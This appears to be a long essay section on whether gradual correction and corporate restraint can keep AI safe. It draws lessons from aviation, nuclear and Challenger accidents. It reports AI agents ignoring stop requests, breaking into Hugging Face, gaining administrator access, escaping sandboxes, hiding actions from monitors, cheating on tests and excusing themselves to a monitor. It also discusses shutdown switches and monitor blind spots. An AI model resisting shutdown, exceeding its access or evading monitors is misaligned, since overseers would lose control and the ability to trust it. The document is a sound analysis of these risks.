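| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

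So when an agent can't check a signature, some of its disobedience is reasonable caution. An agent that stops whenever a file tells it to would be easy to sabotage, and a person who receives an unsigned order to abandon a job might also ignore it. On these tasks, Fable 5 obeyed every request it could check and was hard to fool with requests it couldn't verify.

But in the real conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain everything. Some agents said they kept going because their work was unfinished, and others treated the order as a reason to hurry. When a budget warning told Kimi K3 to stop, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In nearly a fifth of the failures in the real conversations, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which is closer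 to a clerical error. In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the agent carried on with the task without refusing or postponing.

These results are encouraging for the best models. Grok 4.6 almost always stopped, although its predecessor had the worst results in Palisade's study. The two tests are too different to show whether models have improved, because Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown program, while Biyani and colleagues recorded only how models responded to a request to stop. Their test would not detect an agent that persuaded its operator never to make that request. GPT-5.6 Sol also did very well on their test, yet it took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a model that is willing to stop can still act in ways that people would want to prevent.

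As with escapes from a sandbox, even a very small failure rate matters when there are many agents. Suppose OpenAI had asked all 1,200 agents on the message board to stop, and each had ignored the request with a probability of 0.3%, independently of the others. On average between three and four would have carried on, and the chance that every one of them stopped would have been

0.997^1,200 ≈ 3%

Asking an agent to stop lets it finish a step and leave its files in order, much like a category 1 stop. The request needs to be backed by a category 0 stop, which ends the program or cuts the power without the agent's cooperation. Engineers know how to build one, and an agent's intelligence doesn't help it against a switch it cannot reach. But the switch does have to be out of reach, and in July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. They could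 still be shut down because their operators knew which computers they were on and were prepared to lose the work.

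## Correction by trial and error

Stopping a faulty machine gives its builders time to repair it. The sixth premise in the case for confidence is that people survive the early mistakes and learn from them. It assumes that capability grows gradually enough for builders to find and fix each fault before the next one matters, so it is another claim about time:

time from first mild failure to first serious one > time to find the cause + time to fix it everywhere

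Suppose household robots sometimes grip too hard, and engineers need a year to correct the grip. If weak robots break cups for five years before anyone sells a robot strong enough to break an arm, nobody gets hurt. If the strong robot goes on sale six months after the weak one, it will probably hurt somebody before engineers have corrected the grip.

### The case for gradual progress

Brooks (2017) compared people who fear a sudden, hostile superintelligence to screenwriters who add one invention to the world and leave the rest alone, as in *Blade Runner*, where a detective calls an almost human robot from a pay phone. Brooks argued that long before anyone builds a murderous machine, somebody will build a less intelligent one that is belligerent, and before that, machines that are grumpy or merely annoying. He expected people to adapt to each machine and change the next. He also expected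 new machines to spread slowly, because replacing equipment is expensive. In 2017 he still saw factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990.

So far, events have followed roughly the order he predicted. OpenAI's o3 cheated on programming tests a year before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and neither event was a catastrophe. But an early warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI had two warnings in the weeks before the break-in.

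Brooks's essay also contains a reason to doubt his conclusion. He wrote that deep learning took thirty years to develop and then succeeded suddenly, which nobody had predicted, and that other neglected ideas might do the same. He meant this as a warning against extrapolating smooth curves, but a sudden advance could also skip the mildly troublesome machines that he expected to come before dangerous ones.

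In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Yann LeCun denied that superintelligence will arrive as a single event. He expects builders to make a machine about as intelligent as a cat, learn to put guardrails on it, and work upwards from there, correcting the guardrails they get wrong. He compares this to turbojets, which engineers refined for decades without finding a general principle that made them safe. Their work made the engines both better and safer.

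LeCun agrees that today's language models are not controllable, and expects safe machines to have a different design. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he said that a few conceptual breakthroughs must come first. If he is right, the experience engineers are gaining with language models may not carry over to the machines that matter most.

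The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most detailed version of this argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without escaping human control. Narayanan's slides of the same title distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, the products that use it, their early adoption and the wider adaptation that follows. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit. Driverless cars took more than two decades because developers could expand their fleets only as fast as safety allowed. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like that make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about rapid progress in the laboratory because they think the risks come mainly from using AI, not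 from developing it.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that cautious institutions don't set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The forecasters also doubt that driving reveals a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They agree that progress will be continuous, but argue that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

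The Hugging Face break-in supports the reply on one point, since the harm came mostly from an unreleased research model that nobody had adopted yet. Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument about slow adoption covers jobs, not misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that they don't expect a smooth transition by default. They want society to invest in withstanding and repairing damage. They point out that automated tools for finding security flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet are now used mainly by defenders. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, says they are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035 but that this isn't the question that matters.

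### How flying became safe

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that trial and error can make a dangerous machine safe. According to the insurer Allianz, American airlines had 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than two per million ten years later. So few jets were flying in 1959 that a handful of crashes could produce that year's rate. For 2025, the International Air Transport Association counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide, about 0.2 per million.

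Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk to passengers worldwide over a longer period.

| Period | Chance of dying, per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. The latest years have been worse. Accidents killed 244 people on board in 2024 and 394 in 2025, when most of the deaths were in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad. There are only seven or eight fatal accidents a year, so this could easily be chance.

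The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how the correction worked. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. Engineers did not know why, so they made dozens of changes that might help and put the aircraft back into service. About two weeks later another one broke up and killed 21, and the British authorities withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Salvage ships raised much of the first wreck from the seabed, while engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the fuselage burst at the corner of a window. The metal had cracked from repeated stress, and manufacturers have designed against such cracking since.

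Correction worked for the Comet, and for aviation in general, under four conditions:

1. Failures were visible. Nobody can overlook a missing airliner.
2. Society could survive them, although the passengers did not.
3. Investigators could trace them to a cause. Until they had, engineers were repairing the wrong things.
4. The failure recurred more slowly than engineers could fix it, because the authorities stopped the flights in the meantime.

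Jet engines, LeCun's example, met these conditions with a lot of help from regulators. American regulators make manufacturers fire birds into a running engine and break off a fan blade at full speed, although LeCun said that engines had no specific safety provisions apart from good design and that AI therefore needs none. Regulators also long kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. In 1985 they raised the limit to 120 minutes for aircraft with reliable engines, and in 1988 to 180 minutes, for which engines were expected to shut down no more than about once in 50,000 hours. Twin-engine jets now cross oceans because regulators let their use expand only as their record improved.

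### Driverless cars and AI agents under the same conditions

Driverless cars crash in public, and their makers have to report the crashes. Companies can still try to hide the details. After a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, the company sent federal regulators a report that left out the dragging, and it later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for the omission. But the car had recorded the incident, and the facts came out within weeks.

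The failures of AI agents are much easier to miss. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. Reporting rules help only if somebody notices the failure and the rule covers it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that important gaps in the European rules could let events like the Hugging Face break-in go unreported. It mentions two further incidents that came to light only later, a May 2026 incident involving the software package registry RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

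People can also see a failure and learn the wrong lesson from it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham et al., 2026) describes how this happened at NASA. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets. Managers took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Eventually, engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to go ahead. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the rule of three, that record was compatible with a disaster on as many as one flight in eight.

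Barkett and colleagues see the same habit in AI companies, which treat each release without a catastrophe as justification for the next. Because they chose three famous disasters as their cases, they can explain how organisations drift into danger but, as they acknowledge, not how often that drift ends in failure. Aviation regulators also learned from flights that went well, but they counted engine shutdowns as evidence of risk even when the aircraft landed safely.

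Society can survive the crashes of driverless cars, and it has survived every failure of an AI agent so far. Yann LeCun expects this to continue. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft do, but will not wipe out humanity. By contrast, according to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of such disputes, Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.

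Yampolskiy's standard is too strict, at least arithmetically. Suppose the chance of a failure that society can't recover from is 1% a year. If that risk stays constant, the chance of society getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it halves every ten years, which is close to aviation's pace, the chance is about 82%. The software never becomes perfect in this example, but the later risks are so small that they add little to the total. But aviation's risk fell partly because investigators learned from the worst crashes. People can't learn from a failure that ends civilisation, so they would have to learn enough from milder ones.

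Tracing a failure to its cause is fairly easy with a driverless car, because the car records what its sensors detected and engineers can replay the scene with new software. AI agents also leave detailed records, which investigators used to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack message by message. But these records show only what an agent did and wrote. The cause of its choices lies in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Anthropic changed its explanation of what Mythos 5 had done within two months. Developers can retrain a model and check whether the behaviour becomes rarer, but this is more like the changes engineers made after the first Comet crash, before they had found the crack that caused it.

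How often a fault recurs before the repair is ready depends on how much people use the machine in the meantime:

expected repeats = failures per hour × hours of use per day × days until the fix

Suppose a fault causes one accident in a million hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day will have an accident every 100 days on average. If the repair takes 50 days, the chance of another accident in that time is a little under 40%, and grounding the fleet removes that risk. Suppose an AI agent has the same fault and 100,000 copies run day and night. Even if the developer fixes it in five days, about 12 more accidents happen before the fix.

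The 737 MAX didn't meet this condition, because a second plane crashed while Boeing was still working on the repair. Driverless cars should do better, since a company can update all of them remotely, but Waymo's cars kept entering closed construction zones after an update meant to stop them. Developers can update an AI agent just as quickly if it runs on their own servers, but they can't repair a model whose weights anyone can download, because old copies will keep the fault for as long as somebody runs them.

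### Normal accidents

Correcting faults one at a time assumes that accidents come from faults that engineers could have found. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if each part is about as good as people can make it. He sorted systems by how interactively complex and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads from one part to the next faster than people can intervene.

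| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Post offices, most factories | Dams, railways |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |

Perrow expected normal accidents, or system accidents, in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. A university has complex interactions, so small failures combine in strange ways all the time, but people have days or weeks to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled and can fail quickly, but people understand how.

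His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after a test, and a repair tag hung over one of the indicator lights. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let out pressure. The valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open. Its light on the control panel went out anyway, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

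Cooling water now poured out through a valve that the operators thought was shut. Emergency pumps began to replace it automatically. But water was boiling in the reactor, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the tank where the operators measured its level. The gauge showed the tank was nearly full. Because they had been trained never to let it fill completely, the operators cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before somebody closed off the stuck valve, and about half the core melted.

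None of these failures was remarkable on its own. Perrow pointed out that the first four happened within 13 seconds, before the operators could have done anything wrong. Barkett and colleagues add that staff had become used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting them.

But Three Mile Island was also a failure of ordinary correction. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that the same fault could end much worse at another plant. The warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. After the accident, the American nuclear industry set up an organisation to share such reports between plants. Perrow could reply that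 plants report a great many small faults, so the valve is easy to recognise as the important one only with hindsight.

### High reliability

A group at Berkeley thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts published a study of American aircraft carriers. At busy times, a carrier lands an aircraft about once a minute on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, weapons and young sailors. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, and gave authority to whoever knew most about the immediate problem. The most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. In a story from this literature, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in. The ship sent all its airborne aircraft to bases on land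 until the tool was found, and the next day the seaman's commander praised him at a ceremony.

The group found similar habits in air traffic control. When traffic built up, other controllers gathered behind the one in charge to watch for mistakes, and supervisors could divide the airspace among more people. The engineer Nancy Leveson, a critic of both schools, has argued that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct errors. Her point weakens the group's evidence against Perrow but offers some hope, because it means engineers can reduce coupling on purpose.

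### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to favor the Berkeley group's theory over Perrow's, but Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives.

Several false alarms happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other airfields. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters and prepared to take off before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They were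 confused because a training tape was simulating an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

One safeguard created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If a nuclear explosion had cut off contact with the base, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the attack that the crew was there to report.

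Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. Extra safeguards had sometimes made the system harder to understand, and the armed forces had learned less from near misses than the Berkeley group would have expected. Officers had careers to protect, so their reports tended to blame individuals, hide errors or describe narrow escapes as proof that the safeguards worked.

But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because it predicts that accidents are inevitable but not how often they will happen. Perrow put aircraft in his most dangerous group, yet flying became 39 times safer. The theory is compatible with that improvement, so it is a poor guide to whether correction will work. It is more useful for identifying systems in which engineers should expect surprises.

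AI agents fit that description well. Nobody expected OpenAI's agents to leave one another notes in a package store. Once they had a message board, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others before a person had read it. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's term to AI well before such agents existed, and warned that technologies that spread rapidly or have to operate under competition can upset stable arrangements for governing them.

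### Layers that fail together

Suppose four layers of safeguards protect a complex system, and each fails one time in ten when somebody needs it. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a common cause, such as a power cut, that defeats all four layers 1 time in 100. The probability becomes

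0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

which is about a hundred times higher. Two more layers with the same weakness would reduce the total only from 1.01% to 1.00%. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to about 0.51%.

In May 1983 the same maintenance mistake on all three engines nearly destroyed an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to Nassau. The jet could fly safely after losing one engine. But mechanics had replaced a small plug in each engine's oil system and left out the sealing rings, so oil leaked from all three. The crew shut one engine down when its oil pressure fell and turned back towards Miami, and then the other two stopped. They restarted the first one and landed with all 172 people unhurt. American rules for long flights over water now generally prevent the same mechanic from doing the same job on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft.

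The engines, though identical, would have been independent enough if different people had serviced them. For AI agents, the equivalent precaution would be to keep any one model or team from being responsible for several layers. Developers often monitor a model with another that they trained in much the same way, so the two may share blind spots. Anthropic's monitor that accepted Mythos 5's excuse shows what can go wrong. Limiting which computers an agent can reach complements such a monitor better than adding a second monitor does, because the agent can't get around the limit by persuasion.

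### Whether correction can keep pace

Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe explicitly depends on gradual progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as developers add computing power, research effort and data. It also expects users to find capabilities that the developer has missed. But capabilities that grow smoothly with these inputs can still grow very fast if the inputs increase quickly, and the paper acknowledges strong arguments for rapid acceleration.

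Gradual improvement in general ability can also produce a sudden improvement at a particular task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps, and an agent has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in 90%. Someone who watched only for complete attacks would see almost none until a modest improvement at each step made the agent a serious threat.

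Institutions change slowly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) accepts that companies will spend more on safety as AI takes on critical work, but argues that markets and other human institutions adapt too slowly for people to rely on this alone. The 2011 edition of the main standard for industrial robots was not replaced until 2025. The International Organization for Standardization says a new standard usually takes about three years.

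METR's measurements give a rough idea of how far AI moves in that time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that the length of task models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months, including one in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026. If a fault first appears in agents with a time horizon of h₁ and becomes dangerous at h₂, and the horizon doubles every d months, the warning time is

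d × log₂(h₂/h₁)

Suppose a fault appears when AI systems can do 10-hour tasks and becomes dangerous when they can do 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work. People would have 28 months to correct it if each of the four doublings takes seven months, and 16 months if each takes four. A standard that takes three years to write would arrive too late in both cases. A developer that can retrain its model in a few months would be in time if it noticed the fault at once.

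The formula assumes that the trend continues. Nobody can now confirm this, because the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's reliable measurements by its May 2026 update, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A longer time horizon also doesn't make every fault proportionally more dangerous.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. An Epoch data insight from September 2026 puts the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month, 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, which is close to the trend. Progress on individual tests has been far less steady than on the index. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score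 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* However, Epoch corrected the set between those dates.

### Machines that improve machines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, gave a reason to expect much faster progress. His argument, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, goes like this:

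1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.
4. There would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

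Good's argument doesn't show that the explosion would be fast, because its premises allow progress to speed up or slow down. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to design the second, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so every later generation arrives within two years. But if each improvement is harder and takes 20% longer than the last, the intervals grow to about 14, 17 and 21 months. The argument also starts with a machine better than people at everything, whereas today's models help with only some parts of research.

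New evidence for a feedback loop appeared in September 2026. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems had begun to improve themselves across the industry. All three claims come from companies that sell the models, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its percentages.

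Other evidence from that month suggests that the loop is still weak. Over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If research had become several times faster, Epoch's index would probably have accelerated, but it hasn't.

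The work that people still do limits the gain. If Claude's 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. (This treats Anthropic's percentage as a share of working time, which it may not be.) At 90%, by the same calculation, it would go ten times as fast. A loop could therefore look weak for years and then speed up considerably as the last human tasks disappear, so steady progress to date is only moderate evidence against Good's argument.

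The same loop could speed up correction. A model that does research could also look for faults, trace their causes and test repairs. In its plan, Google DeepMind expects safety work to need a lot of help from AI. The inequality at the start of this section still holds if repair speeds up as much as capability does. But people would depend on the models to report faults honestly, including faults the models share, and today's models still sometimes cheat when their work is scored.

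## Restraint by builders and governments

Engineers can correct a dangerous machine more easily before it goes on the market. The seventh premise in the case for confidence is that builders will hold such a machine back, because nobody would build or release a machine they could not control. This requires the people in charge of a project to recognise when a machine is beyond their control, and to hold it back even if that costs them money or lets a rival get ahead. Builders with poor tests may not recognise the danger, and even honest and competent builders may not hold the machine back if their rivals don't wait.

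### The argument from engineers' good sense

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), argues that stories of runaway AI depend on engineers being brilliant and foolish at the same time. They have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet careless enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. His argument has roughly these steps:

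1. A machine can't take over the physical world unless people connect it to a large part of the world's equipment.
2. Anybody who could build such a machine would be a very good engineer.
3. Good engineers test a machine before they entrust anything important to it.
4. They would therefore discover that it was dangerous while it could still do little harm.

Pinker adds that people can always imagine a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off, but that the remedy is simple: "Don't build one." As evidence that people are this sensible, he cites the fall in death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport, which are down more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

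The first step is the weakest, because people rarely hand over control in a single decision that they could refuse. OpenAI gave its agents a package store as an ordinary convenience, and by July 2026 the agents had used openings like this to gain administrator access to a research cluster. Pinker was right when he wrote, seven years earlier, that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab.

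The third step assumes that testing is safe. It usually is for a toaster, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Pinker's evidence about accidents is strong, but it supports a slightly different conclusion from his. He credits the improvement to governments as well as engineers, who learned from accident statistics and responded with many regulations and design changes. The record is therefore good evidence of what engineers do when regulators are watching and earlier accidents have taught everyone what to look for, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a new kind of machine and few rules.

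### Why sensible firms may release too early

A commercial version of the argument is that unsafe products don't sell, so a company that wants to make money will make safe ones even if its engineers aren't wise. Russell's household robot that cooks the cat is a hypothetical example, and Cruise is a real one. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of a 2023 accident in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service after spending more than $10 billion on it.

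But a company also loses money if it waits while a competitor sells. Suppose two firms have each built a machine that needs another year of testing. Each can wait or release the machine now. In the table, the first number is firm A's gain and the second is firm B's.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B waits, firm A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. Both firms release and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

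Now suppose that a firm pays a penalty f whenever it releases early. Releasing is worth 4 − f against a firm that waits and 2 − f against a firm that releases, while waiting is still worth 3 and 1. Waiting is better in both cases if

f > 1

so any penalty above 1 makes waiting the dominant strategy. The penalty can be a fine, a loss of customers, or the harm that the firm expects its own machine to do to it. In these terms, Pinker and the people who trust the market believe that f is already above 1, and people who fear a race believe it isn't.

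The penalty has to be likely as well as large, because a fine of 3 that a firm has a 25% chance of paying counts as only 0.75. The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If A faces a penalty of 1.5 and B faces none, A waits and gets 1, while B releases and gets 4. This is why companies often object to strict rules in only one country, and governments worry about restraining only their own companies.

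Firms that expect to compete again can sometimes hold back even without a penalty for releasing early. Suppose another round follows each one with probability d, and each firm waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round. Waiting is worth 3 in each round, or 3/(1 − d) in total. Releasing now is worth 4 in this round and 2 in each later one, or 4 + 2d/(1 − d) in total. Waiting is at least as good when d is 0.5 or more. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing and neither believes, as many people in AI companies more or less do, that the winner of this round will win for good.

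The penalty can also be too low because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose an early release earns a company $100 million and carries a 1% risk of an accident that costs $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so the release is a bad idea. But if the company is worth only $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, and its own expected loss is $50 million. Because that is less than the release earns, managers who calculate everything correctly could still release the machine.

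A third problem arises even if every firm wants to do the right thing. Suppose a machine is in fact unsafe, and five firms that could each release it have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

When any firm can act alone, the most optimistic firm decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. More careful testing makes each firm less likely to err, but the chance that at least one will err rises with the number of competitors.

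### The Challenger launch decision

NASA managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers had warned them about the seals in its booster rockets. The managers knew how dangerous rockets are, and no rival was about to launch its own shuttle. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that people had followed the rules and had gradually changed what they counted as normal, though she had expected to find managers who broke the rules to keep to their schedule.

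She called this the normalisation of deviance. Each time engineers found unexpected damage to the seals, they formally acknowledged the higher risk, analysed the damage, and concluded that the seals had enough margin to fly again. The next safe return seemed to prove them right. In mid-1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for every flight that followed.

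On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, held a conference call with NASA. Cold stiffens rubber, so the boosters' rubber seals would close gaps more slowly. Thiokol recommended waiting to launch until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

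Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour. Its senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote, and NASA accepted the new recommendation. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

The engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to launch, but they left out the data that would have helped them most. Their charts covered only flights with damaged seals, and there was damage at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

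The commission blamed Thiokol's managers more directly than Vaughan did, concluding that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Both explanations are probably right. Commercial pressure made the managers want to say yes that evening, and normalisation made it seem reasonable to do so. Normalisation is more troubling for Pinker's argument, because it means people running a dangerous project can believe they are being careful when they are not.

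### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed more restraint in the second half of 2026 than sceptics would have predicted. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools on its research clusters, then let individual jobs resume after checking them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also suspended reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

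OpenAI said these steps caused significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, a permanent expense that competitors without such monitoring don't have.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and halted most internal use of them with tools. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its own restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11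 days after the pause began.

OpenAI wanted to resume training and decided for itself that it was safe to do so. It is hard to say whether it resumed too soon. Asianet Newsable quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses, from a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

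Still, the comparison with NASA favours OpenAI. Thiokol had ordered parts for a better joint by the summer of 1985, but the shuttles kept flying with the old one. OpenAI stopped while it made its repairs, and it looked for faults by trying to cause them. According to The Straits Times, it has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that wanted to protect its sales would have avoided telling them if it could.

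Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models in the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI gave up more in late September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of what the premise predicts, because the company withheld a finished product after finding that it could not trust it. The decision was easier because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market.

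The training pauses were too short to be a hard test of restraint. If AI capabilities double every four months or so, an 11-day pause forgoes about a tenth of a doubling. Pausing for a year while competitors carried on would be a harder test.

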